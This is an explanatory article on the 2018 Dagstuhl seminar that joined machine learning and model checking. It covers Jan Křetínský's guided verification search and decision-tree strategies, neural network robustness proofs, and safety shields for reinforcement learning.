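# The 2018 Dagstuhl Seminar "Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces" and Jan Křetínský's Part in It

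## The two research fields, the seminar's aims and its report

Dagstuhl Seminar 18121, "Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces", was a research meeting on how two branches of computer science could help each other. Machine learning builds programs that improve with data. Model checking is a way to prove, by automatic and exhaustive search, that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. The seminar took place from 18 to 23 March 2018 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in rural Saarland, south-western Germany. Its four organisers were Nils Jansen of Radboud University Nijmegen, Joost-Pieter Katoen of RWTH Aachen, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind in London, and Jan Křetínský, then at the Technical University of Munich (TU München). Including the organisers, 41 researchers took part. The meeting's web page, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Model Checking Join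 Forces*, has the organisers' plan for the week, their short summary and the list of participants.

### What a Dagstuhl Seminar is

Dagstuhl was modelled on the mathematicians' research institute at Oberwolfach. In the late 1980s the German Informatics Society noticed how many computer scientists were visiting Oberwolfach and decided that their field needed its own venue. The centre dates from 1990 and occupies a manor house from 1760. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Jahresbericht Annual Report 2018* (2019), a small group of scientists proposes a topic and a guest list, and the centre's Scientific Directorate reviews the topic, the guests and the proposers. An accepted seminar takes place 6 to 18 months later. Participants need a personal invitation from the centre, which also pays part of the costs so that doctoral students can come.

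Seminars have places for about 30 or about 45 people and run for three or five days. Seminar 18121 was of the larger and longer kind. In 2018 researchers submitted 136 proposals, of which the directorate accepted 81, and the centre hosted 65 seminars and workshops with 2,230 participants. Almost half of these had never been to Dagstuhl before, and about 79% worked outside Germany. (For Seminar 18121 the share was 33 out of 41, or 80%.)

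The format suits people whose problems overlap but who go to different conferences. The organisers largely choose who attends, so any list of "challenges" from such a seminar reflects who was invited as well as the state of the field.

### Model checking, in brief

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking computer systems. *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems*, by Luca Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues, defined verification for an earlier Dagstuhl seminar as assessing how well a system meets a specification or requirement. Verification is formal when it results in a proof or a disproof. Bortolussi, of the University of Trieste, was later one of the 41 participants in the 2018 seminar.

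Model checking does this in three steps. An engineer first describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them. A state of a lift controller, for example, would record the floor, whether the door is open and which buttons are lit. The engineer then writes a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Specifications are often written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the lift never moves with its door open" or "whenever somebody presses a button, the lift eventually comes". Finally, the tool explores the states that the system can reach and either proves that every behaviour fits the specification or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation.

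Model checking has two weaknesses that matter here. First, the proof is about a model, so it holds for the real system only to the extent that the model matches it. Second, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty components with ten states each give 10²⁰ combinations, and a program that visited a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. Real tools use compact encodings and other shortcuts to avoid visiting states one at a time, but many large designs still have too many states for them to handle.

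### Decisions under uncertainty

Many systems do not behave the same way every time. The usual model for them is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Some communities call it a policy or a controller.

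Take a delivery robot in a building with a staircase. The short corridor gets it to its goal with probability 0.9 and sends it down the stairs with probability 0.1. On the long way round it arrives with probability 0.5 and falls with probability 0.01. Otherwise, with probability 0.49, it meets a closed door and returns to the start. Let *x* be the best achievable probability of arriving without a fall. Then

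*x* = max(0.9, 0.5 + 0.49*x*).

The solution is *x* = 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, and the strategy that achieves it is to take the long way every time. A computer can find this value by starting from *x* = 0 and applying the right-hand side again and again, which gives 0.9, then 0.941, 0.961, 0.971 and so on. For larger models there is one such equation per state:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · V(*s′*),

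with V fixed at 1 in goal states and at 0 in failure states. This is the core of probabilistic model checking. If the specification demands a safe arrival with probability at least 0.95, the long way satisfies it and the short corridor does not.

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of model, but the probabilities are unknown. The learning program, or agent, tries actions, receives rewards and gradually works out a strategy that earns a high total. Suppose the robot's designer gives 10 points for a delivery, deducts 1 point per attempt and forgets to deduct anything for a fall. The short corridor then earns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points on average. The long way earns about 7.84, because the robot needs almost two attempts per delivery. An agent that learns the highest-scoring strategy will therefore choose the short corridor and fall down the stairs five times as often as necessary. A penalty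 for falls fixes this example if the designer thinks to include one, but the robot still learns about the stairs by falling down them.

A guarantee is a proved statement about behaviour that holds either with certainty or with a stated probability. Probabilistic guarantees are natural where the knowledge comes from trials. Estimating one unknown probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent trials under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, and a realistic model contains thousands or millions of such probabilities. When there are too many situations for a table, researchers store what the agent has learned in a neural network, a function with many adjustable numerical parameters. Nobody can tell from those numbers alone what the strategy will do in a situation that never came up in training.

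### The exchange the organisers proposed

In their motivation text, the four organisers described each field as lacking something the other had. Machine learning was moving into applications such as autonomous driving, where unsafe behaviour must be ruled out or at least made unlikely, and where a learner may take dangerous actions while finding a good strategy. Model checking offers guarantees, but it needs a well-defined model, and its industrial users still had trouble with large applications. The organisers hoped that machine learning's ability to process large data sets would make it possible to verify more realistic systems. They listed nine research questions under three directions for discussion: safety in machine learning, explainability in both fields, and the scalability and applicability of formal verification.

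Five of the nine mostly ask what formal methods could do for learned or uncertain systems:

- What does verification mean when the model is not well defined and keeps changing, and what sort of guarantee should one then give?
- How can models and guarantees stay valid as new observations arrive?
- How can a verification procedure take in human feedback, which might help with problems of validity in machine learning?
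- Can verification find counterexamples in rare corner cases, for use as training material?
- Can the verification of probabilistic programs, meaning programs that make random choices, help people understand the results that both fields produce?

The first question is the most basic, as the robot example shows. The equation above gives a proof only because someone supplied the numbers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. If these are estimates from last month's trials and the building has been recarpeted since, it is unclear whether the proof still applies to the robot.

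The remaining four questions are about how machine learning can help verification. Can it make verification scale? Can it do so where the user needs a guarantee with no allowance for statistical error? Can a classifier (a program that learns to sort items into classes) find a good abstraction, a grouping of states that shrinks the model without losing what matters for the specification? And can learning turn error traces and automatically constructed controllers into something a person can read? Křetínský's research belongs mainly to this group.

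The question about hard guarantees contains the main tension, because learning generalises from examples and is sometimes wrong, whereas a proof must be correct. The two are compatible if the learned component only makes proposals and a conventional algorithm checks them, since a bad proposal then wastes time but does not make the result incorrect. The first five questions have no equally simple division of labour, because there the learned component itself acts in the world.

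### From nine questions to eight challenges

After the seminar, the organisers published a list of eight "great challenges" for combining the two fields, based on the discussions and on input from all participants. The summary lists them as headings, without ranking or explanation. The table pairs each challenge with the closest item in the earlier text.

| Challenge after the seminar | Nearest item in the motivation text |
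|---|---|
| Safety verification of deep neural networks | Safety in machine learning, as a general direction; no question mentions neural networks |
| Formal program synthesis and analysis using machine learning | Machine learning for scalable verification; the synthesis of programs is new |
| Representation of strategies and controllers | Making constructed controllers understandable |
| Explainable artificial intelligence | Explainability, as a direction and in two questions |
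| Challenges for machine learning in motion planning | Autonomous driving, only as an example |
| Guarantees on reinforcement learning in verification | Machine learning for hard guarantees |
| Social and legal issues in artificial intelligence | None |
| Exploiting weaknesses in reinforcement learning | None; training on counterexamples comes closest |

The clearest additions are social and legal issues, motion planning (computing a path for a robot or vehicle) and the weaknesses of reinforcement learning. Deep neural networks and reinforcement learning are the subject of three of the eight headings, although the motivation text does not mention either by name. The original questions were about machine learning in general, and the participants moved the agenda towards the techniques that were then spreading fastest.

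Some of this probably follows from who was there. Rudy Bunel of the University of Oxford and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of Google, for instance, were both working with Kohli on proofs about neural networks. Attendance does not explain the entry on social and legal issues, since the participants were computer scientists and engineers, with no legal scholar among them. That entry seems to express a shared concern rather than a research programme they were equipped to carry out. Human feedback and guarantees that still hold when new data arrive have no separate headings in the final list, but the participants may still have thought them important, as either could fit under a broader title.

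### Who came

Ten of the 41 participants worked in the United States and 31 in Europe, including eight each in Germany and Britain. Each organiser had at least one colleague from the same institution at the seminar, and ten participants came from the organisers' four institutions. Tobias Meggendorfer came from Munich with Křetínský.

Most of the participants were formal methods researchers who wanted to work with machine learning, but enough machine learning specialists attended for the two fields to hold a discussion. The formal methods researchers included Kim Guldstrand Larsen of Aalborg University, one of the creators of UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for systems with timing constraints, as well as Roderick Bloem of TU Graz and Jean-François Raskin of the Free University of Brussels. The small industrial group consisted of Kohli and Jonathan Uesato from DeepMind, Dvijotham from Google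 and Marc Brockschmidt from Microsoft Research. A few academics with a background in machine learning also took part, including Guido Sanguinetti of the University of Edinburgh and Manfred Jaeger of Aalborg. Others, such as Jana Tumova of KTH in Stockholm and Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin, worked in robotics and control.

### The seminar of August 2017

Dagstuhl had held seminars on the overlap between these fields before Seminar 18121. A three-day seminar in 2016 dealt with machine learning for the analysis of running software, and Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminar 16172* describes a second day spent brainstorming in small groups. Seminar 17351, "Machine Learning and Formal Methods", was much closer in subject to Seminar 18121. It ran from 27 August to 1 September 2017, less than seven months earlier.

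Susmit Jha, Andreas Krause, Sanjit Seshia and Xiaojin Zhu organised that earlier seminar. Krause and Zhu are machine learning researchers, while Jha and Seshia come from formal methods. The 2018 team was less balanced, with Kohli as its only machine learning specialist. The earlier organisers' aims, set out in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Formal Methods*, were also wider. They pointed to four trends: the use of machine learning where safety matters, the construction of programs and controllers from examples, the role of a teacher (human or otherwise) in guiding a learner, and the use of learning to improve automated proof. The nine session topics ranged from probabilistic programming and safe learning-based control to theorem proving. The 2018 organisers replaced "formal methods" with "model checking" in their title and, as their keywords show, included quantitative verification,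 which deals with probabilities, time and cost.

The organisers of the 2017 seminar worked hard to mix participants from the two fields. They held tutorials to establish a common vocabulary, tried to include speakers from both fields in each session, and randomly changed the seating at meals while keeping about equal numbers from each field at every table. A joint session with a parallel seminar on floating-point programs included a panel on numerical problems in machine learning software. Afterwards one participant told the organisers that he had started a new research project as a direct result, and others were planning joint workshops at the main conferences of both fields. Seshia, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning and Formal Methods (Dagstuhl Seminar 17351)*, concluded that the meeting had created new links between the two communities.

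Only two participants from the 2017 meeting returned in March 2018: Seshia, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT. The 2017 page lists 33 participants, though the organisers speak of about 40. The second meeting brought a largely new group to the subject, including many European researchers in probabilistic model checking and automatic controller construction. Two almost separate networks of researchers had arrived at the same idea within a year, which suggests that the interest did not depend on any one group of organisers.

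### The published report

*Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces (Dagstuhl Seminar 18121)* (Jansen, Katoen et al., 2018) documents the week in 20 pages. It appeared in the periodical Dagstuhl Reports, volume 8, issue 3, pages 74 to 93. Schloss Dagstuhl has published the periodical since 2011, with twelve issues a year that each cover one month's seminars (Schloss Dagstuhl, *Dagstuhl Reports*). It is free to download.

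*DagstuhlReports Overview*, Schloss Dagstuhl's guide for organisers, lists the standard parts of a seminar report: a summary, an overview of the talks with their abstracts, and further results, for example from working groups or sessions on open problems. According to the guide, the reports are needed because the centre's funding scheme requires quality assurance and documentation.

A Dagstuhl report is good evidence of what a group of specialists was working on and worrying about in a given month, but weak evidence that any particular method works. Its abstracts of talks leave out most of what a reader would need to check a proof or repeat an experiment. When a speaker reports that a technique scales or a strategy is safe, the support for that claim is in the research papers.

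The report is also not a good measure of what the meeting led to. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl's Impact*, a separate list of publications that grew out of the centre's events, has well over a hundred entries for 2018 but none for Seminar 18121. The list depends on authors to report their work, so the gap may mean only that nobody did. However, the organisers of the 2024 successor seminar, including Jansen and Křetínský, wrote in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy* that they were building on "various collaborations and results" from the 2018 meeting.

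## How machine learning can speed up verification and simplify its results

Thirteen months before the seminar, Křetínský (2017) compared formal methods and machine learning in *(Learning to) Learn to Control*, a talk at another Dagstuhl seminar, this one on robots and autonomous systems. Formal methods are precise, but they scale badly and can be hard to use. Learning scales well and finds simpler solutions, but its guarantees are weaker. He repeated the comparison in *Learning Small Strategies Fast*, a talk at the Alan Turing Institute in London (Křetínský, 2018), and ended with a list of questions, including how far verification should compromise for the sake of scale and whether it has to compromise at all. In his slides, he listed some uses of learning that need no compromise, including a faster way to compute strategies and a more compact way to write them down, both of which he had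 worked on.

### A search between two bounds

The faster method comes from Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*. Křetínský was one of the eight authors. Their task was to find the highest probability with which any strategy reaches a goal in an MDP. The usual method updates every state again and again, so the whole model has to fit in memory, even though a good strategy may hardly ever visit most of it. The authors adapted a technique from research on planning, bounded real-time dynamic programming, which works as follows:

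1. Give every action in every state a lower bound L of 0 and an upper bound U of 1. In goal states both bounds are 1, and in dead ends both are 0.
2. Simulate a run from the start. In each state, take the action with the highest upper bound (at random if several tie) and draw the next state from the model's probabilities, until the run reaches the goal or a dead end.
3. Go back along the run and recompute the bounds of each action taken as a weighted average over its possible next states: U(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · U(*s′*), and likewise for L. The bounds of a state are the highest U and the highest L among its actions.
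4. Repeat until the two bounds at the start differ by less than a chosen precision ε.

Suppose that action A leads to the goal with probability 0.90, to a dead end with probability 0.05 and into a huge unexplored region with probability 0.05. Action B reaches the goal with probability 0.50 and otherwise ends in the dead end. The region still has its initial bounds of 0 and 1, so

L(A) = 0.90 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.90

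U(A) = 0.90 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.95.

Both bounds for B are 0.50. A would be better even if the region contained only dead ends, so the bounds prove that A is better without any run having to enter the region. Two simulated runs are usually enough to find this proof. Both actions start with an upper bound of 1, so after one run tries an action and lowers its bound, the next run takes the other. Only one in twenty runs that take A enters the region.

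The specification determines whether the algorithm needs to search further. A requirement of at least 0.85 is already known to hold, and one of at least 0.96 is already known to fail. If the user wants the probability itself to within 0.01, the algorithm has to explore the region, but only roughly. The region contributes 0.05 times the gap between its own bounds to the overall gap, so narrowing its gap from 1 to just under 0.2 is enough.

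Learning affects only where the algorithm searches. The bounds stay correct because each new one is an average of correct bounds, weighted by the exact probabilities.

When the probabilities are unknown, the 2014 paper offers a second algorithm, which replaces the exact average with an average over observed next states. Its bounds are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that they may be wrong with some small probability that the user sets in advance. For a model with 1,000 combinations of state and action, a tolerance of 0.01 for each estimate and an overall error probability of 5%, the paper's formula requires about 116,000 visits to a combination before each attempt to update that combination's bounds. The paper's experiments covered only the version with known probabilities. Křetínský ended both of his talks with questions that included "When is PAC enough?"

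### Why cycles block the upper bound

The averages keep the upper bound correct, but they do not always lower it. For example, a robot can walk back and forth between two rooms. The second room also has a door, which leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and to a dead end otherwise, so the true value in both rooms is 0.5. At first, every upper bound is 1. The first attempt at the door lowers the door's bound to 0.5, but the bound for walking from either room to the other stays at 1, because the room it leads to still has a bound of 1. The algorithm always takes the action with the highest upper bound, so the simulated robot keeps walking back and forth forever and the bounds for both rooms stay at 1.

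The two rooms form an end component, a set of connected states in which some strategy can remain forever. Brázdil and colleagues fix the problem by merging an end component into a single state and deleting the moves inside it. The two rooms become one state whose only action is to go through the door, and the next update lowers the upper bound to 0.5. Merging does not change the answer, because the robot can get from any state in the component to any other with certainty, so they all have the same value. A component that contains a goal state becomes a goal, and any other component without an exit becomes a dead end. Earlier methods searched the whole model for end components in advance. The 2014 algorithm searches only the states it has visited, and does so when a simulated run has gone on for a long time.

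The upper bound also solved a problem in ordinary model checking. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that popular tools used to compute only lower bounds and had no sound rule for when to stop. Many stopped when the values barely changed. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.005, fails with probability 0.005 and otherwise starts again. The true chance of success is 0.5, but the first step of the calculation raises the value only from 0 to 0.005. A tool that stops at changes below 0.01 would report 0.005. With an upper bound, the gap between the bounds is still 0.99 after that step, so the calculation continues. Another group found the same remedy independently, and later model checkers adopted it.

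The 2024 paper is a complete rewrite of the 2014 one and corrects several errors. For example, some of the original proofs were for slightly different algorithms from those in the main text.

### How much time the search saves

The authors compared their program with PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. The times below are from the 2014 paper and are for its largest or second-largest version of each model. The numbers of visited states are from Křetínský's 2017 talk.

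| Model | States in the model | States visited | PRISM | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf (choosing network addresses) | 4,427,159 | 977 | 218.2 s | 2.18 s |
| wlan (wireless network) | 5,007,548 | 1,995 | 82.9 s | 0.43 s |
| firewire (data connection) | 19,213,802 | 32,214 | 245.4 s | 7.90 s |
| mer (access to shared resources) | 26,583,064 | 1,950 | 250.7 s | 2.41 s |

The guided search was 31 to 193 times as fast and visited less than 0.2% of the states. As the wireless model grew from 345,000 to 5 million states, the guided search's running time stayed at about half a second, while PRISM's rose from 7 to 83 seconds.

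Four models are a small sample, and in all of them a few states determine the answer. The method saves much less when a good strategy visits most of the model. Rare events can also slow the search. When the authors changed one probability in the mer model from 0.9999 to 0.0001, the simplest version of the search slowed from 11 to 67 seconds, because simulated runs seldom reached some of the states that mattered. A version that moves to the next state with the widest gap between its bounds took 2.4 seconds and did not slow down.

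### From tables to decision trees

A strategy for a large model is a table with one row per state, and nobody can read a table with half a million rows. This matters in practice because a counterexample in a probabilistic system is usually more than one sequence of steps. If the specification allows an error with probability at most 0.1 and some strategy causes it with probability 0.2, the engineer has to understand that strategy to find the bug.

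In *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues turn such tables into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is *x* at most 2?", whose answers lead to a decision. The researchers first measure each state's importance, which is the probability that a run reaching the target visits that state. They estimate it by simulating 10,000 such runs, and add a state to the training data once for every run that visits it. A standard learning program picks the test that best separates good actions from bad ones, splits the data and repeats this on each part. It then merges small branches, so rarely visited states tend to disappear from the tree. The researchers use PRISM to calculate how well the simplified strategy performs, and simplify it as far as they can while losing no more than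 about 1% of its performance.

The table compares the results with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a standard compact format that tests one bit at a time and stores identical parts only once.

| Model | Rows in the strategy table | BDD nodes | Tree nodes | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 479,834 | 4,233 | 1 | 0% |
| investor (share trading) | 28,151 | 783 | 27 | 0.886% |
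| zeroconf | 60,463 | 409 | 7 | 0.106% |
| mer, with about 10¹³ states | 1,894 | 646 | 19 | 0.692% |

The last model was too large for PRISM's usual method, so the strategy came from the guided search, which had already left out most of the states.

A loss of 1% is acceptable in a bug report, but not in a game against an opponent who can exploit any wrong move. Controller design often takes this form, with the environment as the opponent. *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses trees that reproduce a strategy exactly. The main obstacle was that a single test can be uninformative. For example, if an action is right when exactly one of two switches is on, checking either switch alone doesn't help, and the standard learning method gets stuck. The paper's program then looks two tests ahead.

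They tried this on controllers for a system of washing tanks that share water pipes. The tree was smaller than the BDD in all 394 cases where a safe controller existed, averaging about 24% of the BDD's size. On 976 games from random temporal logic formulas, the tree was smaller in 925 cases and averaged 46% of the BDD's size. A BDD's size depends heavily on the order of its variables, but the comparison was reasonably fair because they used the best of 1,000 random orders each time.

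### Whether smaller means easier to understand

The organisers of the 2018 seminar had asked about readable controllers, and these papers mostly measure readability by counting nodes. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025), Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, including Křetínský, justify this measure by arguing that the smallest explanation is the best, by Occam's razor, and that repeated parts burden a reader as duplicated code burdens a programmer.

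The 2015 trees provide some support for this. From the seven-node tree for zeroconf, the authors could see that two devices end up with the same address when the network detects the conflict too late. The tree for mer led them to a command that sometimes grants a user access at the wrong moment. Such a bug is hard to find from a failed run because the error shows up only after a later step.

But node counts can also mislead. The 2018 program can join several tests with "or" inside one node. For a washing system with five tanks for which no safe controller exists, this shrinks the tree from five nodes to one, but the reader still has to understand the same conditions. The single node for firewire means that every choice leads to the goal, which is useful to know about the protocol but leaves no strategy to explain. The experiments of 2015 and 2018 did not test whether engineers find bugs faster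 with a tree, and the good examples are the authors' interpretations of their own trees.

Křetínský's later work continues to reduce size while controlling the loss more strictly. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) extends the trees to strategies that need memory because they cannot observe the full state. Chakraborty and colleagues combine trees with decision diagrams. Their program takes the tests from a learned tree, merges identical parts as a BDD does, and removes contradictory branches, such as one that requires a temperature to be both at most 19 and above 20. The resulting diagrams were no larger than the trees in half the cases. On average, they closed 88% of the size gap between BDDs and trees.

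*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how much performance to give up for a smaller decision tree. In one example, a robot on a slope has to avoid obstacles and slides downhill in 10% of its moves. An exact tree for the best strategy has 33 nodes. Leaving out states that the robot never reaches reduces it to 21 with no loss of performance. If the user accepts a success probability up to 0.001 below the best possible, five nodes remain, and they amount to "go up to the edge, then right, then down". This rule omits the places where going right earlier would be slightly safer.

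Across 38 benchmark models, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 models with no loss and for 30 with a permitted loss of 0.01. In one protocol for sharing a resource, a tree of 171,373 nodes shrank to a single node because one simple rule was enough. The 2015 method sometimes exceeded the permitted loss. With the new tool, a conventional model checker checks each simplified tree, and if the tree fails, the tool simplifies more cautiously. This guarantee covers only performance. Kinská and colleagues point out that how easy a tree is to understand depends on how complicated its tests are as well as on how many it has.

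### Language models that write proofs

More recent work offers another answer to the seminar's question of how to scale up verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor executes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs and show that none crashes on any input below 64 MB, within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

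The test programs already existed because Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses them to run the libraries on random inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the verification project automatically converted these tests into specifications for Claude to prove. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

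Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody needs to read them, because a small conventional program, the proof checker, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs are one of the best uses of language models because if the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The method also works for difficult mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete machine-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

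Both routes leave the checking to a conventional program, but they differ in most other respects. The 2014 algorithm explores the states of one finite model and learns about that model as it goes. If the probabilities are known, it reaches an answer with probability 1, given enough time and memory. Claude uses general knowledge from its training to write an argument that holds for all inputs at once. No search could go through them one by one, because the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. However, a language model is not guaranteed to find a proof, even where one exists.

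Claude's proofs also differ from the guided search in what they establish. They show that a crash cannot happen, whereas the search calculates how likely an event is and produces a strategy, which a decision tree can make readable. For conventional software, Claude's proofs have removed much of the labour that used to make verification impractical. A proof about the delivery robot would still be only as reliable as the probabilities estimated for it.

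## Checking learned systems and making reinforcement learning safe

In his talk at the seminar on 20 March 2018, Sanjit Seshia used the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera photographs the road, a neural network checks the picture for obstacles, and a controller brakes if the network detects one. The specification is that the car always keeps a minimum distance *d* from whatever is in front of it. In temporal logic, this is written G(distance > *d*), where G means "at every moment".

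This specification does not mention pictures or the network. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a car, but a distance is easy to define and a simulator can measure it.

### Searching for mistakes that cause accidents

An image classifier makes many mistakes, and most of them are harmless. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop, and it has to stay 2 metres away from obstacles. The classifier can miss an obstacle 100 metres ahead for more than 3.5 seconds before the car has to brake, but one 30 metres ahead for only 0.15 seconds.

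Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Seshia had described a way to find the dangerous mistakes in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017):

1. Simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and again with one that is always wrong. The network matters in situations where the first car keeps its distance and the second does not. If even the first car gets too close, the fault lies elsewhere, for example in the controller.
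2. Generate pictures of the situations where the network matters, varying things like the other car's position and the brightness, and look for pictures that the real network misclassifies.
3. Simulate the whole system with these mistakes to see whether the car really violates the specification.

The misclassified pictures can then go into the training data. Seshia's slides compared a network retrained in this way with one retrained by standard data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing pictures. The first network's precision (the share of reported cars that are real) and recall (the share of real cars that the network reports) were both more than 10% higher. The underlying paper, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) by Dreossi, Seshia and others, supports a positive answer to the organisers' question about counterexamples as training material, at least for computer-generated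 pictures. However, there may still be violations even if a search of this kind finds none.

### Proving that small changes have no effect

Several other participants were working on proofs about the network itself. They usually sought to prove robustness, which means that no small change to an input alters the output. If the network labels a picture *x*₀ as a stop sign, it must give the same label to every picture that differs from *x*₀ by at most ε in each pixel. Testing cannot establish this, because even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with only three permitted values per pixel, has about 10³⁷⁴ variants.

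A proof has to handle all variants together. Most of the networks in this research consist of weighted sums and a simple function, max(0, *z*), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones by 0. Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate gives *y* ≤ 2, which is true but too weak. There are two ways to do better.

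- **Split into cases.** If *x* is positive, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. This is exact, but a network with *n* such units can require up to 2ⁿ cases.
- **Use a tighter bound.** Between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is never above the straight line (1 + *x*)/2, and *h*₂ is never above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so *y* ≤ 1 without any splitting. In larger networks such bounds are cheap to compute but can be too loose to prove a true property.

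Rudy Bunel, Kohli and their co-authors worked on the exact search. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), they showed that several existing methods were forms of branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards a case as soon as a bound settles it. The guided search that Křetínský worked on also uses bounds to avoid unnecessary exploration. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Kohli and others took the second route in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018). They framed finding the worst possible violation as an optimisation problem and calculated upper bounds on that violation. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the calculation can stop as soon as one is good enough. Jonathan Uesato joined them for *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018), which uses such bounds during training to make the network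 easier to verify.

A standard test at the time was a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 hidden units. Tools in VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verification that began in 2020, have since handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters. α,β-CROWN, which won every edition from 2021 to 2024, combines two approaches by computing bounds quickly on graphics processors and splitting cases where the bounds are too loose. Large language models are still several orders of magnitude bigger than these classifiers.

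Robustness proofs have limitations besides size. Each proof covers only images that differ from one picture by at most ε per pixel, and it does not establish that the original label was right. Fog or a different camera angle changes pixels by far more than ε, so the proof does not cover such changes.

### Shields

A shield is a separate component, computed from a model of the environment, that blocks or corrects the agent's unsafe actions, so there is no need to analyse the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning seven months before the seminar. Roderick Bloem and Ufuk Topcu, who co-wrote the paper, later attended it.

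The method constructs a shield by treating safety as a game between the agent and the environment. An algorithm starts with the states that violate the specification, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the system into one already included, until there are none left to add. From the remaining states the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

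One of the examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, but it is not told how consumption depends on the water level. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

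The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary. When the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide whether the agent learns from a penalty for its original choice or from the reward that the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases, because the agent's final strategy may still contain unsafe choices.

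They tested shields on the tank, robots in a grid, a simulated car and a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Each shield took less than 7 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still hitting walls at the end of its training. The shielded Pac-Man player cleared the maze from the first game onwards.

### Allowing a small risk

These shields rule out every action that could end badly, however unlikely that is. If other road users may do anything, a shielded car could not drive at all. In *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (July 2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a shield that uses probabilities. Nils Jansen had co-organised the seminar four months earlier and Bloem had attended it, but the paper does not mention it.

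For each action *a*, a probabilistic model checker calculates *p*(*a*), the highest probability of staying safe if the agent takes *a* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield then compares each action with the best one and permits *a* only if

*p*(*a*) ≥ δ · max *p*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Suppose that three actions keep the system safe with probability 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and that δ is 0.9. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the shield blocks only the third action. If the situation gets worse and the probabilities fall to 0.50, 0.48 and 0.20, the threshold falls to 0.45 and the first two actions remain available. A fixed threshold of 0.891 would leave the agent with nothing to do.

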